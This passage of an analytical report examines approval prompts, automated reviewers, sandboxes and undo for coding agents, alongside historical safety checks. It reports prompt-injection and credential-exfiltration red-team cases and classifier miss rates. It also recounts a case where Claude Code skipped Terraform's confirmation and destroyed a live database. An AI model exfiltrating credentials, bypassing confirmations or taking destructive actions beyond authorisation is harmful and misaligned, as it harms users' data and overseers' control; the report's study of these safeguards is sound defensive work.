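
The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier invented example, the second stage prevents about 1,600 false alarms and misses one more dangerous action for every 20,000 actions. Auto mode would hardly work without it. In a session with 300 safe actions, both stages together would block about one. The first stage alone would block about 25, which is more than the limit of 20, so Claude Code would go back to prompting the user.

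The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

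### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on people's own miss rate. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

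The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the prompts added up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer lacked this kind of evidence. Unlike the simulated reviewer, the testers missed five dangerous commands in six almost from the beginning. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who approve quickly also get through more prompts and so may have made up more of the group that reached 50.

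The result is strong evidence against relying on ordinary clicking, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a programmer whose photos are on the computer. Some may also have felt safe because it was a study, as in the laboratory tests of certificate warnings.

The experiment also provides little evidence about people who do read their prompts. The students in the app store experiment, who knew which permissions to refuse, began by refusing 87% of the forbidden apps, close to the classifier's 89%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the students' result suggests that a person who is fresh and knows what to look for can do far better than 13.6%. Anthropic's March warning that auto mode may make such people less safe still applies.

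Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier probably did not come close to that, because its false alarm rate in March was low, but that figure came from different work and an earlier version.

### Flagged sessions and attacks by outsiders

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

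These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and five in each did serious harm. If the systems flagged 79 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic did not publish the numbers that would rule this out.

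Users also choose their mode. According to Anthropic, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand on live systems. If many people do the same, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious. The grading model could also have made errors, but these would explain the gap only if they differed between the two kinds of session. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not cause a surge in serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

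Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with invented attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It improved partly because Anthropic had studied some of the same attacks, but it also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the test could not show much benefit from auto mode, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks even in bypass mode, where only 0.09% succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer, and 19.03% of the time in its Full Access mode. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and the test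 predates OpenAI's updated reviewer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent's work, and prompts limit how long the agent can work alone. The company reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The 25% figure may partly reflect who adopts the mode, since the most active programmers have the most prompts to avoid. These concerns don't make the measurements wrong, and Anthropic also published unflattering ones.

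### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on a harder kind of task. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks whose instructions deliberately left out some of the limits on what the agent may do. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say whose files. Under the benchmark's answer, the agent may delete only the user's own files.

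| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Claude Code's result is based on only 24 forbidden actions, and its reviewer was inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 twice, it approved 10 the first time and 16 the second.

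The reviewers were only partly to blame, because in 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's reviewer approved only 8% of the forbidden actions, and the other two reviewers approved between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked far fewer permitted actions. When the sentence was in place from the start, the agents attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Switching to stronger models had not reliably helped.

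The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the person who made the request knows whose files they meant, and no reviewing model can work that out if nobody has written it down. But a user can state the limits once at the start, which takes less attention than looking for violations in a long series of prompts. Real users will sometimes forget a limit, whereas the researchers took their statements of the limits from the benchmark's answers, so these were always complete and correct.

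The same study also compared reviewers with and without access to tool results. In a common test setup with nine models, reviewers without tool results approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations, even when the limits were stated, because the command contained only the job's number. With tool results, they approved 4%. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does to protect against hidden instructions, therefore makes reviewers much less likely to catch forbidden actions in tasks like these.

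### Sandboxes and why people turn them off

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. The sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on every program a command starts, including Python scripts that rules about the command's text can miss.

The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's passwords to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter other software on the computer to reach the network. Commands inside the sandbox can run without the user's approval, which reduced permission prompts by 84% within Anthropic.

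A sandbox can also stop harm that a classifier is unlikely to recognise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. The instructions mixed ordinary setup steps with one to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would find nothing wrong. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outside address, would have prevented the theft no matter who had asked for it.

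But people need their agents to do things that a sandbox forbids. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* notes that Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software, does not work inside the company's sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. After enough requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, some users turn it off, so it disappears in much the same way as the prompts it replaced.

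*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's own staff switched Codex to Full Access. A sizeable minority let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, and one settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex in its bypass mode.

OpenAI kept the sandbox and added a second agent to review only the requests to leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

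The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreaching. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent could ruin the project's own files there without a review. OpenAI does not rely on the reviewer alone. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its staff to use a sandbox and restricts which internet addresses Codex can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises customers who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

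Anthropic's engineers made a similar point when they described auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". But as of May 2026, Claude Code users had to turn the sandbox on themselves. If it could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. The August announcement made auto mode the default but did not mention the sandbox. Someone who never changes the settings may therefore have the classifier without the sandbox its engineers intended.

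Even a working sandbox can let data out through its exceptions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach very few internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox allowed the transfer because the service was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use someone else's account.

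### Undo in place of a warning

Sandboxes and reviewers are meant to prevent harm, while undo lets the action go ahead and makes the harm easy to repair. Platt and Raskin recommended undo long before coding agents existed. Windows 8 took this approach when it stopped showing a confirmation by default before moving files to the Recycle Bin.

Windows still shows the confirmation, though only for deletions that users cannot undo. Microsoft's *Enable the Windows 8 delete file confirmation dialog* explains that it appears when someone holds down Shift while deleting, which skips the Recycle Bin. According to Tip and Trick's *How to Enable Delete Confirmation Dialog in Windows 8*, it also appears for files on a USB stick or a network drive, which the Recycle Bin does not protect.

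Programmers already have a form of undo in Git, the most common version control software, and Anthropic relies on it when letting agents edit project files without review. Zhong and colleagues point out its gaps. Git records only the files it has been told to track within one project, and people often exclude large or sensitive files. It cannot restore work that the user has not yet saved to its history, and an agent can delete that history. Zhong and colleagues also collected reported incidents and attacks, and 40% of those with a known outcome involved a loss that nobody could fully recover from.

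### Staging an agent's changes

To close these gaps, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for bypass mode. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version, so it can keep working as if the change were real. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files, which the agent cannot do, or discards them.

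YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent finds a problem, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The list of files is based on what the command actually did, so it includes harmful changes even when the command looked safe.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. In the other, it examined the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight projects. In one of these, a tool meant to check code for errors had deleted two source files, which Claude identified as unusual for such a tool. Claude accepted the damage in the other three projects. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and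 deleted the original, and Claude treated this as normal. The real files were still intact in all three, so a user could have rejected the changes.

Nobody tested whether users would do so. The final review is another confirmation, and someone who approves prompts without reading them may commit changes in the same way. It has advantages over a series of prompts because it comes once per session and shows the effects on files, much like the diffs that Wu and colleagues linked to closer review. But a long session can change hundreds of files, and one harmful deletion could be hard to find.

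YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way. For work inside the project folder, the average fell from 0.8 to zero. These figures exclude the review at the end. For tasks this short, one review per task would more than cancel the reduction, but it would add little to a session with hundreds of actions.

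### Judging the effects before keeping them

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes during the session. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that combines undo with an independent reviewer. Caper runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what the command does. A second model, the reviewer, then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the results; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

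The researchers extended the YoloFS tests to 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that used the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart. The table gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe tasks in which the reviewer blocked the necessary command.

| Protection | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
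|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | not applicable |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode did badly because the harm in these tasks was hidden in places its classifier does not check. The researchers also ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the exact figure does not apply to Claude Code as sold. Replacing the classifier with Caper's review, with the same two models, reduced the harm to 6.9%. This indicates that the information reviewed, not the choice of models, made the difference.

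Without that information, Caper's reviewer had to infer the effects from the command and the files it mentioned. It was stricter, allowing even less harm (3.9%) but blocking 61.8% of the safe twins. Users would soon have switched off a reviewer with so many false alarms.

The 35.3% figure for YoloFS makes it look worse than it would be in practice, because no user took part in the tests to carry out the final review that YoloFS depends on. The result does show how far an agent can be trusted to correct itself. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing ended in harm.

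A malicious program could detect that it is being watched in a sandbox and behave well until later, and neither set of tests included an attacker who tried this. Watching commands this way adds little delay, though. The reviewer typically took about three seconds per command, much the same as without the report.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Undo does nothing about leaked secrets, which made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. On another set of 682 tasks, which included many leaks and network transfers, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no protection. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the tests show no benefit from undo on these tasks.

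YoloFS therefore still asks by default before a command reads from the user's home folder, where programs often store passwords and keys. The prompt names the file, not the command, so a user who sees a build tool trying to open a private key has a clear reason to refuse. The user can also refuse permanently, which blocks every command that tries to open that file.

Messages cause the same difficulty, because an agent cannot take back an email once the recipient has read it. Evan Magnussen, the manager at Garner Health who had found lists of approved commands tedious, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work, so he can read each review before it goes out.

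A file system's undo may also be unable to reverse changes to a live database or commands sent to other companies' services. A database may have its own backups, but restoring one can erase everything customers have done since it was made. Caper avoids such harm during its trial runs by cutting off the network, so it cannot test an action whose whole purpose is to change something elsewhere.

Even reversible harm can go unnoticed. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this could be determined, and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the affected user never noticed. Most of these cases were credential thefts that security researchers had demonstrated.

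## What predicts whether a check survives

A check is also hard to defend inside the company that maintains it when the harm goes unnoticed. A company that removes a prompt can measure within days what its users gain. Anthropic reported how much longer Claude worked between interruptions in auto mode, and Microsoft counted the sessions in which UAC irritated people. Companies have no comparable record of the losses a prompt prevents.

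Suppose 100 employees each answer five prompts every working day, or 10,000 a month in total. As in the earlier invented example, one action in 2,000 is harmful and causes a $2,000 loss, each answer costs $0.25 in working time, and users refuse half of the harmful actions. Removing the prompt would save $2,500 a month, and the saving would appear in the first month's usage figures. It would also double the average number of harmful actions that go through each month, from 2.5 to 5, adding $5,000 in losses. But by chance, about one month in eight would have two or fewer harmful actions even without the prompt. Managers looking at such a month could easily conclude that the prompt had been useless.

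### How work drifts towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this kind of pressure makes work less safe over time. People usually have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. As conditions change from day to day, people try small variations and find which take less effort, while managers push for lower costs. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards the third.

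Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. If a system has several defences, breaching one has no visible effect, because the others still work. How far one person can safely cut corners then depends on what other people have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the shipping company had allowed too many passengers, put the crew under time pressure and changed the docking procedure. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see the whole situation. Something similar could happen with coding agents if one programmer turns off the prompts because there is a sandbox, while a colleague who assumes the prompts are still on loosens the sandbox.

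Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe work only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. A prompt that lists the files a command will delete shows that boundary better than an "Are you sure?" prompt.

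Rasmussen's evidence came largely from investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which cannot show how often organisations resist the drift. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, but the simulation included Rasmussen's forces by design, so the result shows only that his theory is consistent. The theory also doesn't explain why Google could make its browser warnings stricter while Microsoft made UAC looser.

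### Zoom gets around Apple's prompt

Sometimes one company removes a check that another company made. In 2018, Apple's Safari browser began asking Mac users to confirm that they wanted to open Zoom, the video-calling app, every time they joined a meeting from a link. TechTarget noted that Chrome and Firefox instead let users tick a box to trust Zoom from then on.

To bypass Safari's prompt, Zoom installed a small web server on each user's Mac that opened the app. According to The Register (2019), Zoom said this let people "avoid this extra click before joining every meeting". AppleInsider quoted the company describing one-click joining as its "key product differentiator".

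In March 2019, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh warned Zoom that a malicious web page could use the server to put a visitor into a call, with the camera on unless the visitor had changed a setting. The server also stayed on the computer after the user uninstalled Zoom, and could reinstall the app when the user visited a web page. Zoom made only a limited fix before Leitschuh published his findings in July. Zoom began releasing an update that removed the server on 9 July, according to the security company Rapid7 (2019).

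Zoom had a commercial reason to remove the click, while its users carried most of the risk. The company changed course once the public could see the danger and knew Zoom had caused it. Apple's strictness may also have backfired. If Safari had offered to remember the user's answer, Zoom would have had less reason to build a workaround that removed the protection against every website.

### Eight possible predictors

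These cases suggest several features that might help a check last. To count as surviving, a check must still apply by default and still be able to stop the action it was designed to stop. The predictions are that a check is more likely to survive if:

- it rarely interrupts people;
- a large share of its alarms are true;
- its maker can remove the causes of false alarms;
- the person it interrupts would also suffer the loss, as Herley's argument about security advice implies;
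- people notice the harm and can trace it to a missing or weakened check;
- the person it interrupts cannot switch it off;
- a law or liability rule supports it;
- no other safeguard could take its place.

The table applies them to six of the earlier cases. Several entries are estimates, because nobody has measured how many of the alarms were true.

| | Windows UAC | Apple's screen-recording prompt | Chrome's certificate warning | Therac-25 comparison of settings | Nurses' double-checks in Sydney | Claude Code's prompts |
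|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Loosened in 2009; stricter version optional in 2026 | Kept, but made rarer twice | Kept and made stricter | Weakened before first use | Kept on paper; 1% done independently | Automated reviewer is now the default |
| **Frequency** | In half of early sessions | Monthly for each app, later less | Once a month or less for most people | Every treatment | About seven doses in ten | Originally every edit and command |
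| **True alarms** | Probably very few | Probably very few | Almost none | Unknown | Many, if minor errors count | Probably few |
| **False alarms removable at source** | Yes, by rewriting programs | No | Yes, by fixing clocks and certificates | No | No | Partly, with a sandbox |
| **Person interrupted suffers the loss** | Usually at home, less often at work | Yes | Yes | No, the patient does | No, the patient does | Often |
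| **Harm traceable** | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Only after several accidents | Rarely | Deletions often, leaks less so |
| **Who can switch it off** | Any administrator | Only Apple | Users can click through, except on some sites | The manufacturer | Nurses, in practice | The user |
| **Legal backing** | None | None | None | Regulators acted after the accidents | Hospital policy only | None |
| **Substitute** | Anti-malware software, in part | None | None | None, since hardware locks had gone | Barcode scanning in some hospitals | Reviewer, sandbox and undo |

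How often people met a check fits these outcomes best. The three frequent checks, which appeared at every treatment, most doses and every command respectively, all weakened, while the rarest check became stricter. The share of alarms that were true fits poorly, because Chrome's certificate warning survived even though nearly all its alarms were false, and the nurses' check weakened even though errors were common.

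The predictors came partly from these same cases, so this comparison is a weak test of them. Three checks not covered in the earlier sections make a fairer test.

### The car that would not start

In August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began requiring seat-belt interlocks in new cars. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were fastened or at least pulled out. NHTSA meant the interlock as a stopgap until airbags or automatic belts were ready. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) says that drivers had defeated an earlier buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them. The interlock was supposed to prevent these tricks.

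The seat-belt interlock increased belt use at first. In a study at 138 sites, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and light. In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. But the gain shrank as motorists disconnected the device. NHTSA might have expected this, because in its one trial before the rule, with rental cars, a third of drivers in each group said they would disconnect a reminder or interlock in their own car.

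Congress ended the interlock requirement in October 1974, after about 14 months. The law, as preserved in the U.S. Code (2009), barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet its safety standard. The same ban applied to any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no sign that anyone had tested this design before NHTSA chose it. When NHTSA later tested it on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% without it. The interlock had been effective but lasted little more than a year. The reminder remained the legal minimum for half a century despite being ineffective, probably because it was too brief to bother anyone.

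The interlock counts against two of the predictions. It had legal backing, but that gave angry drivers a single target and let Congress remove the device from every new car at once. Drivers bore both the inconvenience of the interlock and the danger of riding without a belt, yet many disconnected it. Nearly every trip without a belt ends safely, so people get few reminders of the risk.

Longer reminders later returned, and this time drivers tolerated them. From the early 2000s, NHTSA let carmakers add them. NHTSA's *Technical Approaches to Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020) reports that early versions raised belt use by three to four percentage points, and that the more effective systems were also more annoying. Even so, the vast majority of 2022 models had a front-seat warning that lasted at least 90 seconds, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection,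 Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025).

The main difference is probably how many people the warning interrupts. By NHTSA's figures, fewer than one in five people wore a belt when the interlock arrived. By 2018, about 90% of people in front seats did, so a persistent chime bothered only about one in ten. The Transportation Research Board credits state laws and police enforcement with much of the increase. These helped make riding without a belt rare before belt reminders became stricter, much as free certificates helped make unencrypted sites rare before Chrome's warning about them became stricter. The remaining warnings also go to people at high risk, since 47% of those killed in passenger vehicles in 2018 were not wearing a belt.

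A belt reminder has another advantage over most software prompts, because buckling up makes it stop. With a permission prompt, the careless answer is usually the quicker one. In 2009, NHTSA and Canada's transport department tested a device that made unbelted drivers wait, typically eight seconds, before they could put the vehicle in gear, unless they buckled up sooner. Among 101 commercial drivers, average belt use rose by 37% to 40%.

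In January 2025, NHTSA issued a rule requiring the audible seat-belt warning to continue while a car moves with an unbelted person in a front seat. Carmakers asked for more time to redesign dashboards and test software, and in April 2026 NHTSA (2026) postponed compliance from September 2026 to September 2028. NHTSA delayed the rule because of the manufacturers' costs and did not cite any backlash from drivers.

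### A confirmation that programmers kept

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers, databases and other cloud services from text files. Its "apply" command makes the real services match the files, which can mean deleting something customers are using. Until 2017, the command made its changes immediately unless the user had prepared a separate plan to review.

HashiCorp added a confirmation to Terraform in two steps, which Terraform's *CHANGELOG* (2017) dates to 2 August and 16 November. At first, users could choose to have Terraform list the changes it was about to make and wait for their approval. *Upgrading to Terraform v0.10* explained that many teams ran Terraform from automated scripts, which a sudden change would have broken. HashiCorp gave them three and a half months to prepare before making the confirmation the default.

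Some users still had to do extra work. Gruntwork, a company whose customers use Terraform, warned that the new default would cause problems in automated systems and advised adding the "auto-approve" option, which skips the confirmation. HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v0.11* recommended this option only for unimportant environments. For all others, it recommended that scripts save a plan that someone can review before Terraform carries it out.

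Nine years later, the confirmation is still the default, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. If a script turns off all prompts without approving the plan, Terraform treats the missing answer as a refusal.

Several things probably helped Terraform's confirmation last. One question covers a whole batch of changes, and the list gives the user something specific to check. The confirmation also saved careful users a step, since they no longer had to create a plan with one command and apply it with another. Where the storage system allows it, Terraform prevents colleagues from making other changes while the user decides, so the approved plan stays valid. Mistakes are also often obvious. Deleting a database, for example, takes down the website that depends on it.

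The prediction about the off switch fails here, because anyone can skip the question by typing one extra option. That option may have helped the default survive, since the people most inconvenienced by the question had no need to campaign against it. But it also makes the check easy to lose in practice.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses for programmers, lost his course platform this way in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes letting Claude Code run Terraform. He had moved to a new computer without the file where Terraform records what already exists, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the run.

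Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he gave it an archive from his old computer, and the agent restored the old record, which included the live platform. It said that deleting the duplicates with a single Terraform command would be cleaner. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he did not intervene. The command ran with automatic approval and destroyed the platform, including 2.5 years of students' work. The platform's automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon recovered the data 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

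The confirmation would have listed the live database among the things to delete. Grigorev might have approved it anyway, since he trusted the agent's reasoning, but he had caught the first mistake by reading a similar list. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Terraform's check had survived as a default for over eight years, but the agent skipped it, so it didn't protect Grigorev.

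### Proving who is paying

European law requires banks to use strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer has to prove their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a code on their phone. Some payments are exempt, but shops and banks cannot drop the check just because customers find it annoying.

Nearly all of the check's alarms are false by the standards of most prompts. The Paypers, an industry news site, reported that fraud made up 0.015% of card transactions in the first half of 2023, or about one in 6,700. That rate includes payments made without the check and counts only fraud that still happened, so it can't show how much fraud the check prevents.

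The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. But total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. A&O Shearman, a law firm, reported that fraudulent transfers rose by 24% and fraudulent card payments by 4%, and that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions from strong authentication.

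Criminals increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves. Strong authentication does little against this, because the real customer is paying and passes every test. The confirmation prompt in Hawaii's missile alert system had the same weakness.

The rules on who pays for fraud partly follow this distinction. If a criminal makes a payment without the customer's authorisation, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake banking site. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that the bank had to refund her first and could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove gross negligence. These rules give banks a financial reason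 to keep the check working well.

Customers still bear much of the loss overall. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reported that payment providers in Ireland recorded €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, of which users bore €84 million, about three-quarters.

New European rules would shift some of this to the banks. National governments approved them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that banks would have to refund people tricked by criminals posing as the bank, subject to conditions. Banks would also have to compare the recipient's name with the account number for every transfer, which could give a deceived customer a specific reason to stop. A European Parliament committee backed the rules on 1 December,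 and the final vote is due on 14 December.

Strong authentication shows that a check can last even if it interrupts people often and almost always unnecessarily, as long as companies are legally required to keep it. The interlock was also required by law, but it failed. One possible reason is that drivers saw it as the government protecting them from themselves, whereas bank customers want protection from thieves. Banks also pay for some of the fraud, which gives an influential industry a reason to support the check. Neither explanation has been properly tested.

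### What the cases support

Low frequency is the most useful predictor of the eight. It fits Chrome, Claude Code, the interlock and the later belt reminders, and Terraform's single question for each batch of changes is consistent with it. Strong authentication is the exception, since it survives despite being frequent, mostly because of the law. Makers can partly control frequency. Google made its warnings rare by removing their causes, so the ability to fix false alarms at source also appears to matter. Microsoft had that ability with UAC but still loosened the prompt, because it showed prompts to everyone before the causes were fixed.

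The share of alarms that are true does not, by itself, predict much about whether a check survives. It affects whether a prompt is worth having, as the earlier formula shows, but people react to how often they are interrupted and can seldom tell how many of the alarms were true.

The prediction about who suffers the loss needs changing, because drivers and computer owners often give up protection even though they are the ones at risk. It may matter more whether the company that controls the check pays when it fails. Banks pay for unauthorised payments and keep authentication, while Zoom, which did not expect to pay for the risk it created, removed Apple's prompt. This version fits the cases better, but fitting an explanation is easier when the outcomes are already known.

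Checks seem to come back when people can trace harm to their absence. Before an accident, the friction is already there, but the harm is only a possibility. Zoom removed its server after Leitschuh's report, Hawaii required a second officer after the false alert, and Grigorev began reviewing plans after losing his database.

Making a check hard to switch off keeps individual users protected, but it can also provoke a workaround, as with Safari, or a political campaign, as with the interlock. A check that is easy to switch off may remain the default while more and more people turn it off. A good substitute makes removing a check safer, as undo did for the Recycle Bin question, but a company or regulator may accept a substitute that does nothing, such as the chime that replaced the interlock.

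Nine cases are too few to show how much each predictor matters. Eight predictors allow 256 combinations even if each has only a yes or no answer. The cases also probably leave out checks that survived without trouble, because those attract little attention. The Therac-25 is famous because patients died, and UAC because so many people complained.

Terraform's confirmation shows that a check can last even though some users have to work around it, and the interlock shows that legal backing is not enough to preserve one. To estimate how strongly frequency or liability affects survival, researchers would need to list every confirmation in a range of programs at some past date, score each one on those factors without knowing what became of it, and then follow it through later versions. Terraform's public change history would make this possible for one program, but many commercial products have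 no record that detailed.

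## Designing approvals for AI agents

Frequent approval prompts tend not to last, so the makers of AI agents have to decide what role to give the person who used to answer them. One view is that agents should ask people for approval less often and rely more on automated reviewers and sandboxes. The other is that working with agents makes people worse at supervising them, so designers should protect the supervisor's attention and skill.

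### Ask less, or help people pay attention

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards asking users for approval less often. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. Human reviewers also tire and stop paying attention, as in Turan's simulation. On this view, people should be asked only about the few decisions that software cannot make well.

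*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the supervisor. It starts from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when the machine needs help. People who use agents must also do their own work while judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them.

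Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, and many judge agents partly by how users respond. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

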